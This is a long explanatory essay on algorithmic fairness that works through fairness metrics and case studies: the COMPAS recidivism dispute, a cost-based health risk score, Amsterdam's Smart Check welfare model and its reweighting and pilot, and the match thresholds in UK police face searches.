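# Whose fairness? Who benefits and who bears the costs when AI systems are called fair

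## What it means to call an AI system fair

Algorithmic fairness is a field that draws on computer science, law and philosophy to study how automated systems treat different groups of people. Most of its examples are systems that sort people or cases, such as software that estimates which defendants will commit another crime, which patients need extra care or which benefit claims deserve a second look. The field now also studies systems that generate text and images. When a company or public authority calls a system fair, it usually means that the system has met some measurable condition, for instance that it wrongly accuses women no more often than men. Such a condition is a fairness target, and a statement that a system treats groups fairly is a fairness claim.

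In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness*, Kong (2025) writes that researchers have proposed more than twenty criteria for fairness. Kong argues that disagreements over which one is right look mathematical but come from different views of what equality requires.

### Five questions

A fairness claim is complete only when it specifies which groups it compares, what quantity it compares between them, which cases it covers, how closely the groups must match, and who is made worse off when the system meets that target.

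The claim that a fraud detector treats the sexes equally is incomplete. A full version might be: "Among men and women who applied for housing benefit in one city last year, and whose papers were in order, the shares that the detector flagged differed by less than two percentage points. The city achieved this by investigating some men whom it would otherwise have left alone." This version is clumsy, but an outsider can check it, and those men can object to it.

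A protected group is one that a law, policy or test singles out for comparison. Testers most often choose race and sex. One reason, according to the textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*, is that many societies have been organised around both, so people who lose out on jobs because of their race or sex may also find it harder to get education, credit and housing. That is a good reason to start with race and sex, but not to test only those, because other societies are organised around other divisions.

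The margin matters because exact equality almost never occurs in real data. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes the best-known convention, which comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission: no group's acceptance rate should fall below 80% of the rate of the most accepted group. If 25% of women who apply get an offer, at least 20% of men who apply should too. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 20/25, or 0.8. The 80% threshold is a rule of thumb, and no theory of fairness yields it rather than 75% or 90%.

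### The four outcomes of a prediction

The quantity takes longer to explain because the same mistakes can produce several different numbers. Suppose a city uses software to choose benefit applications for investigation. The software scores each application and flags those that score above a threshold set by officials. Of 100 applications, 20 contain a serious error, and the software flags 25.

| | Serious error | In order | Total |
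|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that truly has the property in question, here 20%. Ten people whose applications were in order face an investigation. There are three common ways to express this as a percentage, all accurate, so a press officer can quote the lowest figure and a critic the highest. The false positive rate is the ten as a share of everyone whose application was in order (10 out of 80, or 12.5%). The false positive share is the ten as a share of the whole group (10 out of 100, or 10%). The false discovery rate is the ten as a share of everyone the system flagged (10 out of 25, or 40%).

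Statistical parity requires the system to flag or select the same proportion of every group, regardless of base rates or whether its decisions are correct. If a second group of 100 applicants had only ten serious errors, the system would still have to flag 25 of them to match the first group, including at least 15 people whose papers were in order.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Lowering it would catch some of the five applications that the system missed, but would also send investigators to more of the 80 people who had made no serious error.

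Somebody also has to fill in the columns by deciding which applications really contained an error, so the "truth" in such a table is often another person's judgement. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, writing about a welfare model in Amsterdam, counts an unflagged applicant as a true negative when human case workers agreed that no investigation was necessary.

### The COMPAS dispute

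The field's most famous argument began in 2016, when reporters at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, examined COMPAS, a commercial score that rates crime risk from 1 to 10. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes ProPublica's method. The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and compared errors among 7,214 with two years of records. They treated a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as re-offending. Readers can calculate every measure defined above from the published counts.

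| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Share with a score of 5 or more | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False positive share | 21.8% | 14.2% |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Low scores among people with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that sold the score, rejected the finding of racial bias. It compared rearrest rates among defendants with a medium or high score, which were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a court could read such a score roughly the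 same way for either group.

Both sides had their arithmetic right. Kong reads the exchange as a clash between two ideas of equality. Under the first, society should spread the burden of misclassification evenly, and no group should carry more of it because of race. Under the second, a system is fair if people with the same score present the same actual risk. One can describe the second standard in terms of a burden too, the chance that a person with a high score has been misclassified. People who will never re-offend have the most to gain from the first standard, while the second protects people with high scores and the judges who rely on those scores. When base rates differ between groups, a system generally cannot satisfy both standards. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) starts from this result and develops a broader account of fairness.

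The size of the gap also depended on the threshold. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or higher as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged.

To meet the newsroom's standard, the county could have raised the threshold for Black defendants. This would have released more people who would go on to be arrested again, and the burden would have fallen on anyone they harmed. Or the county could have lowered the threshold for white defendants, which would have marked more harmless white people as dangerous. The entry on algorithmic fairness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the complaint that a person fares worse than others do from the complaint that she does not get the treatment she is due, two complaints that are easy to confuse. Lowering the threshold for white defendants would address the first complaint, but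 more people would then have grounds for the second.

### What the system predicts

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute accepted a new arrest as the outcome to predict. But arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do, so the base rates in the table may contain a bias that no comparison of errors would reveal. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) could measure this type of bias directly in health care, because its data included both what a system predicted and what the prediction was supposed to stand for.

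The system chose patients for high-risk care management, a programme with limited places that gives people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and prompted doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th. The manufacturer had trained the system to predict each patient's medical costs, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. The researchers compared scores, costs and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

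The score was fair when judged by cost, in much the same sense that Northpointe had in mind. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But the score was badly unfair when judged by illness, since at the 97th percentile Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Both findings hold because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, on average $1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions. The paper lists poverty, poor transport, distrust of the medical system and the attitudes of doctors as likely causes. Whatever the causes, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to reach the same score, and many who were as sick as the white patients on the list were left off it.

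Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. The Black share rose to 46.5%. Since the number of places stayed the same, every Black patient who gained one displaced a white patient who was less ill. Most people will think the exchange is justified because the sicker patient gets the place, but the other patient still loses one, and a complete fairness claim would include that loss.

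The 46.5% figure relies on patients' actual illnesses, which no forecaster knows in advance. For a more practical comparison, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the same patients and looked at the top 3% of scores from each. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the predictor estimated total cost, 21.0% when it estimated avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it estimated the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-condition predictor was less useful to anyone mainly concerned with spending, because the patients in its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost predictor.

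Doctors' discretion did little to reduce the racial disparity. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been chosen at random within each band of scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the disparity. By one measure, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed only the model's target, to one that combined health with cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

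### Procedure and outcome

The health system did not use race as an input, so it was fair by one common standard. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made: whether the same rules apply to everyone, whether people can foresee how the rules will work, and whether the decision-maker can give reasons. Outcome fairness concerns who ends up with what.

Automated systems can meet the procedural standard easily, perhaps too easily. The handbook chapter *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that they apply their rules consistently almost by nature, and that data analysis can make nearly any difference between people look relevant. Its example is an automatic speeding fine, which is attractive because a politician pays the same as anyone else, but a driver rushing to a sick relative in hospital also pays the same. The chapter still treats procedure as necessary, because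 people form legitimate expectations based on existing rules, and an authority that drops a rule whenever it dislikes the result will disappoint those expectations.

Leaving race out of a calculation can produce uneven results. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) compares two versions of a medical risk score, one with race as an input and one without. The race-blind version underestimated the risk of Black participants, partly because family history records were less complete for some racial groups than for others. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% were Black under the race-blind version and 74.4% under the adjusted one. Critics of such adjustments had feared that they would instead move Black patients into lower risk categories and so cause them to miss screening. That might well happen with other data,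 so the finding is not a general case for using race. Correcting the outcome in this way also means treating people differently by race, which some people consider unfair in itself.

### Aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act according to human intentions or values. A system that competently pursues something other than what people wanted is misaligned.

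By that definition the health system was misaligned, since it targeted cost when patients needed it to target illness. Yet a hospital that aimed to hold down spending got largely what it wanted. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives a general account of this kind of divergence. It borrows an idea from economics, in which a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. Alignment can fail because the system's formal objective is a poor stand-in for the real goal, because the people in charge cannot see or verify what the system does, or because the principals want different things. The principals include both those who build, sell, regulate and use a system and those it merely affects. Since a system can serve the first group well and the second badly, LaCroix thinks we should ask whether it is aligned enough,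 for whom, and with what trade-offs, and that it is a mistake to ask only whether it is aligned.

That wording covers the margin, the groups and the cost, but not the quantity to be measured. LaCroix argues that measuring how far a system falls short of a complex goal requires a precise statement of the goal, and that anyone who had one would have trained the system on it. LaCroix concludes that for sufficiently complex goals the measurement is impossible in principle. The health case supports this only in part. Researchers found that a count of chronic conditions was a better measure than cost, and the manufacturer began retraining on it. But the count is also a proxy, since two patients with four conditions each may need very different amounts of help.

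Some philosophers hope that people who cannot agree on a target can still agree on a fair process for choosing one. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict over who has the authority to decide. However, an agreed process may still settle on a poor stand-in, and the people affected may still be unable to check the result. Those with more power, expertise and information will also tend to have more say in the process. The patients in the health programme had even less say than this would give them. By industry estimates, risk scores of the same kind cover roughly 200 million Americans a year, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that many people do not know that health care uses such algorithms.

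## Amsterdam's welfare check: equal errors for which groups?

Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients before it let software pick out doubtful welfare applications. The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019 and stopped it in November 2023. The city had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most of the accused were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam tested its own system for bias before it affected any applicant, and gave reporters the code and the aggregate results, so outsiders can examine its fairness claim in unusual detail.

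### How Smart Check chose applications

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the process the city wanted to improve. A caseworker reads each application and can refer doubtful ones to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced, and payments may arrive late during the investigation. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told the reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

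Smart Check would replace the caseworker's initial review. City officials wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding real errors. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

The model scored each application on 15 features, such as earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the system sent any application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation.

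People still made the decisions after an application was flagged. According to the entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement officer checks whether the flag is sound, another investigates, and an employee of a different department decides on the benefit. A count of false positives therefore combines wrongly flagged applicants who would only have had their papers read again with others who would have had a visit from an investigator.

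The model learned to identify doubtful applications from 3,400 past investigations, which city staff had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, the model would have learned to do the same, and any test against those labels would have scored its biased predictions as correct. The files were also unrepresentative, since more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit recipients.

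### Why the city chose the false positive share

Officials decided that Smart Check would be fair if every group had the same false positive share (wrongly flagged people out of everyone in the group). They had considered what a needless investigation does to people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate (wrongly flagged people out of everyone flagged) because they thought it concerned how efficiently the model predicts and neglected the effect on vulnerable groups. This slightly understates its value, since it also measures a burden, as in the COMPAS dispute.

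Lighthouse Reports published the following results for the original model. The last two rows follow from the others by arithmetic.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of true cases caught | 44.4% | 59.2% |

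Non-Dutch applicants were flagged more often and had a higher false positive share and false positive rate. But a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so judged by the false discovery rate alone, the model would have appeared biased against the Dutch.

The base rates come from dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate. Both have the same numerator, the number of people wrongly flagged, so the result is the proportion of the group whose applications were in order. For Dutch applicants this is 13.70/25.86, or 53.0%, which leaves a base rate of 47.0%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68/43.88, or 40.3%, which leaves 59.7%.

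These figures can't be taken as the error rates among Amsterdam's welfare applicants. The newsroom had results from three datasets (the training and test files, a trial on recent applications, and the live pilot) and did not say which one these figures came from. Base rates around one half fit the training and test files. The trial is another possible source, because the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants is 29% higher than that of Dutch applicants, close to the 30% that the newsroom reports for the trial. But in the trial, experts rechecked the applications that the model had flagged, and calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing which unflagged applications were in order. The training and test files are therefore the more likely source.

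The high base rates limit what the city's target could achieve. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 13.7% of both groups, it would still have flagged 25.9% of the Dutch and 34.0% of the non-Dutch people whose papers were in order, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch had their papers in order. An honest non-Dutch applicant could reasonably ask why such a system counts as even-handed. The problem would probably be much smaller among real applicants. If 5% of Dutch and 10% of non-Dutch applications contained serious errors, wrongly flagging the same share of each group would bring the false positive rates within about 6% of each other.

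### Why the measures cannot all be equal

A short derivation shows how the measures depend on one another. Let p be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate (the share of true cases that the system flags), and PPV the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate).

Correct flags make up p × TPR of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so wrong flags make up p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV of the group. People whose applications are in order make up 1 − p of the group, so dividing by 1 − p gives the false positive rate (FPR):

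FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For Dutch applicants the three factors are 0.888, 0.656 and 0.444, which multiply to 25.9%. For non-Dutch applicants they are 1.482, 0.500 and 0.592, which multiply to 43.9%. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants is 1.70 times as high, and the base-rate factor is 1.67 times as high. The other two differences almost cancel out. The model's flags against non-Dutch applicants were more often right, which lowers their false positive rate, but it flagged a larger share of their true cases, which raises it. Nearly all of the gap in false positive rates therefore comes from the difference in base rates, which comes from labels that caseworkers supplied.

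The impossibility result follows from the same equation. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, and the system makes any false positives at all, their false positive rates can match only if their base rates match. Chouldechova published this result for yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related theorem for scores, which Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, sets out. It concerns three conditions:

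- Of the people with any given score, the share who turn out positive equals that score in every group (a score of 0.7 means 70%). This is calibration within groups.
- People who truly are positive have the same average score in every group.
- People who truly are negative have the same average score in every group.

No scoring method can meet all three unless the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. Hedden points out that this applies to human judgement as much as to software, so Amsterdam's caseworkers could not have met all three either.

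The theorems are less restrictive than people often suppose, because a system can equalise two of the quantities in the equation if the third varies. With the base rates above, for example, Smart Check could have had equal false discovery rates and equal false positive rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But enforcement would then have been unequal, since Smart Check would have caught only about 60% as large a share of true cases among non-Dutch applicants as among Dutch ones.

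Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger claim, comparing the choice between measures to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. A counterexample based on the newsroom's own figures shows that this is false. It uses a hypothetical, more accurate model and the same base rates, rounded to 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The model flags 23 of 100 Dutch applicants correctly and 13 wrongly, and 36 of 100 non-Dutch applicants correctly and 16 wrongly.

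| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | Imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 16.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| Share of true cases caught | 14.8 | 11.1 |

Every gap shrinks, and both groups see fewer wrong flags and fewer missed cases. The theorems allow every measure to improve, even though they rule out equality on all of them. A perfect model would still flag non-Dutch applicants at a rate 13 percentage points higher, because it would reproduce the difference in base rates. The newsroom is right in the narrower case where a developer cannot make the model more accurate and merely shifts its errors from one group to another. Some other measure will then usually get worse.

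### Reweighting the training data

Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

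The city had also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's tendencies. But the model was more biased overall against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, and the team knew the city would cancel the project unless they could correct this.

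They turned to reweighting, a technique that changes how much each past case counts during training. A model normally learns by reducing its total error over all past files, with every file counting equally. Invented numbers make the change easier to follow. Suppose there are 100 files from Western nationals, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 from non-Western nationals, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The developer then takes these steps:

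1. Give each worthy Western file a weight of 1.25, so that the 40 count as 50.
2. Give each Western file that was in order a weight of 0.83, so that the 60 count as 50.
3. Give each worthy non-Western file a weight of 0.83, so that the 60 count as 50.
4. Give each non-Western file that was in order a weight of 1.25, so that the 40 count as 50.
5. Train the model again on the weighted files.

Both groups now appear to have a base rate of 50%. A feature that is merely common among non-Western applicants is now less useful to the model as a warning sign, but features that separate good applications from bad ones within each group are still useful. Amsterdam raised and lowered its weights this way. The developers needed past applicants' nationalities to set the weights, but the finished model did not use nationality to score anyone.

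Reweighting worked by the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. But the gap in false discovery rates, which already disadvantaged Dutch applicants in the published figures, grew substantially.

Reweighting also widened an existing disparity for full-time parents, whom the original model had wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports found this in its own tests, and a city spokesperson later confirmed that the official bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. The city had corrected the model for nationality alone and had not checked the effect on parents, so it made the model less fair to them without deciding to.

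Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in a letter that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He argued that such patterns would be hard to detect.

### The live pilot

In spring and summer 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications (accounts of the exact months differ). Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The caseworkers it was supposed to improve on were biased in the same directions.

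It also failed at its practical task. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would uncover a real problem hardly changed. The newsroom blames the excess flags on the threshold. The model was trained on files in which more than half the cases deserved investigation, so a threshold of 0.56 flagged too many people in a population where far fewer did. The city could have raised the threshold, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction, and no one has established the cause.

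Some of the gap between women and men may have been chance. The reporters do not give the number of wrong flags for each sex, but if the pilot covered equal numbers of men and women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. The smaller groups that worried De Zwart would be even harder to assess, because dividing the applications by sex, nationality, parenthood and four age bands would leave about 50 people in each group, and perhaps five wrong flags.

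The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that Smart Check appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters are more convincing on performance because they worked from the pilot's aggregate counts, while the platform gives no figures. But "inconclusive" may well be the fairer description of the bias results. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model.

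### The decision to stop

Amsterdam's audit office had just urged the city's executive to make decisions about the fairness of algorithms itself, and to discuss with the elected council how certain the city should be that it had excluded bias before calling a system fair. The executive accepted the advice in October 2023, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*. It also agreed that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in an algorithm's.

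The following month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the executive member responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The elected council backed him the next April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom nobody had asked to prove that they did not discriminate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that stopping was also a decision, in favour of a process with its own biases. The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold software to a higher standard than humans. A partial answer is that a model applies the same mistake to every application in the city, while caseworkers differ from one another and an applicant can argue with them. That may justify stricter tests for software, but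 it does not justify leaving the caseworkers' bias alone, and Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first saw the plans in late 2021. It objected to the use of age as a warning sign for fraud, the amount of personal data involved and the lack of democratic control. In response, the designers removed age and some other features. The council still called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, but the city continued. The council argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

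This objection would apply even if Smart Check had equal false positive shares across groups, because it would still have subjected every applicant to automated suspicion for the sake of a small number of cases. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, agreed that the existing process also discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the constant demand that recipients document every change in their lives.

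### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

The city assumed that it is unfair for one group to suffer more wrongful flags than another. Several philosophers deny this, including Long (2020) in *Fairness in machine learning*. Long's main example is a teacher who gives every paper an A or a B. In each of two discussion sections, 20% of the Bs are mistakes. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A, and two of them get a B. Section 2 has ten such papers, and four of them get a B. If a B counts as a flag, the false positive rate is 10% in Section 1 and 40% in Section 2.

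A student in Section 2 whose A paper got a B can complain about the mistake. But Long argues that he can complain of unfairness to his section only if he has a reason to wish he had been in the other one, and he has none, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. Long adds that equalising the rates would mean raising grades in Section 2 or lowering them in Section 1, and that fairness gives the teacher no reason to do either.

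This argument is strong as long as the student takes his own paper with him. But an even-handed teacher would misjudge roughly the same share of good papers in both sections if those papers looked alike. For the teacher to systematically misjudge more of them in Section 2, as in Long's numbers, the good papers there must look more like B papers. Similarly, an honest applicant in Amsterdam who has moved often since arriving in the Netherlands has many addresses on file. These may count against him in the model, so he does have a reason to wish for the housing history of someone born there.

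Grant calls this kind of problem evidentiary unfairness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, disadvantaged people often lack the features that would show them to be reliable, even when they are. Long could reply that the complaint is then about the evidence or about society, and that the false positive rate is only a symptom. That seems partly right, and Long accepts that unequal rates can be a sign of unfairness elsewhere. But the rates are still worth monitoring if a city has no other way to detect that unfairness.

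Hedden reaches a similar conclusion by imagining people who flip coins. In a simplified version, there are two rooms of 20 people, and each person has a biased coin. In one room, ten coins have a 90% chance of landing heads and ten have a 10% chance. In the other, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. The predictor knows each coin's true chance and predicts heads whenever it exceeds one half. Nobody could predict better, and both rooms have a base rate of 50%. Yet the expected false positive rate is 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Hedden considers this predictor plainly fair, so he concludes that fairness cannot require equal false positive rates. Of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, only calibration within groups may be necessary for fairness.

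Critics object that Hedden's rooms, unlike real social groups, have no history. Lazar and Stone think that a model's weaker performance for a disadvantaged group matters when it stems from past injustice and developers could fix it without unreasonable harm to others. By that standard, non-Dutch applicants have only a modest complaint on the published figures, because the original model misjudged 42% of them and 40% of Dutch applicants. Hedden also limits his conclusion to predictions, and says that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. Amsterdam's officials wanted to use predictions to distribute investigations, so his argument does not settle whether they chose the right target.

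Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes a middle position. She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives between groups, because a difference may reveal that a decision-maker worries less about wrongly accusing one group than another. Such a difference is a reason to suspect unfairness but is not unfair in itself, since different base rates can also produce it. In the published figures, the original model made 52 false accusations for every 100 missed cases among Dutch applicants, and 73 among non-Dutch applicants. Under Hellman's approach, the city would have to investigate that difference before deciding whether to remove it. She also argues that greater accuracy lessens the problem, which fits the imagined model above.

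Calibration, which Long and Hedden both favour, also has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hu's objection that a score can be calibrated for men and women, or for Dutch and non-Dutch people, but not for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate. De Zwart's worry about migrant women is another form of this objection. A score calibrated to the judgements of Amsterdam's caseworkers would also reproduce any prejudice in those judgements. Long sees this danger in the COMPAS case, where arrests are used as a proxy for crimes.

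Long's own proposal concerns the threshold. Setting one means weighing the harm of a needless investigation against the benefit of a justified one. In the simplest model, the decision-maker should investigate when the probability of a serious error exceeds harm/(harm + benefit). A threshold of 0.56 then implies that a needless investigation does about 1.27 times as much harm as a justified one does good, whether or not anyone in Amsterdam intended that weighting.

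This holds only if a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance. Suppose half of the training files deserved investigation but only 7% of live applications did, and the two sets were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 would then mean a chance of about 9%, and the city would in effect have treated a needless investigation as a tenth as important as a justified one. No measure of equality between groups would have exposed this error, because it affected everyone.

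Long thinks that different thresholds may be justified, whatever the base rates, if a wrongful investigation harms one group more than another. Amsterdam could have made this argument. After the childcare scandal, a letter from an investigator might well frighten a migrant family more than a Dutch one, and a family without savings suffers more when a payment is late. Both differences would support a higher threshold for investigating these families. But the point about savings applies equally to poor Dutch parents, and reweighting by nationality did not help them.

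Requiring equal error rates can also do harm when being flagged is a benefit. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had never applied. If such people were more common among migrants, a rule of equal false positive rates would make the city stricter with migrants when it chose whom to contact, and fewer of them would hear about money they were due. Long uses a similar example against the rule. The city chose its target because needless investigations harm people, but that reason would not apply here, since an unnecessary letter about benefits does very little harm.

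## Face searches by British police: who pays for a stricter match

In September 2024 British police chiefs learned that the software they use to identify suspects from photographs was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the suspect was a woman, Black, or aged 40 or under. They set the software to require a closer match, which greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs reversed the change a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. In Amsterdam the dispute was about how to share a burden among the people the model was used to assess. Here a fairer system might also disadvantage victims of crime, who are not included in the test results.

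### How a search works

Police often have a picture of a suspect from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media, but no name. A trained operator can submit the picture to the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share. Software compares the face with about 19 million custody photographs, which police take of people they detain, and lists the most similar ones that score above a threshold. The operator looks through the list and passes any likely match to an investigating officer. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software, officers must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for corroboration before they act on it.

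A false match directly affects someone in the database who looks like the person in the submitted picture, rather than the person pictured. That lookalike may have to explain where he was on the night of a crime, and he may have no criminal past. Wilding and Milmo, in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, found that the database includes large numbers of people who were never charged. Police also keep photographs that they should have deleted. Computer Weekly reports one official estimate of "hundreds of thousands" and another, from a former biometrics commissioner, of "several million".

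### The laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software, which comes from the company Cognitec. For the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers used pictures of 401 volunteers to search for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. The Metropolitan Police had recruited the volunteers from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras.

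In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. The true match rate is the share of these searches that found it. In another 3,914 searches, the database had no photograph of the volunteer, so any match was false. The false match rate is the share of these searches that returned a match. At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, so the table omits the false match column for that threshold.

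| Person in the picture | True matches at 0.9 | True matches at 0.85 | True matches at 0.8 | False matches at 0.85 | False matches at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 95.3% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
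| White women | 92.1% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 0.8 the police would find 99 of every 100 suspects who are in the database. This would benefit victims and anyone those suspects would have gone on to harm. The burden would fall on innocent people who resemble a suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so a search for an unknown Black woman is by far the most likely to implicate an innocent Black woman. This is hard to see in the combined figure for Black people, 5.5%, because it includes Black men, whose rate is only 0.4%.

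At a match threshold of 0.9, innocent people in every group are safer from false matches, especially Black women. But the police would miss 8 in 100 of the suspects they could have found, and 17 in 100 when the suspect is a Black man. This helps those suspects but harms their victims, and it might also harm someone already under suspicion whom a correct match would have cleared.

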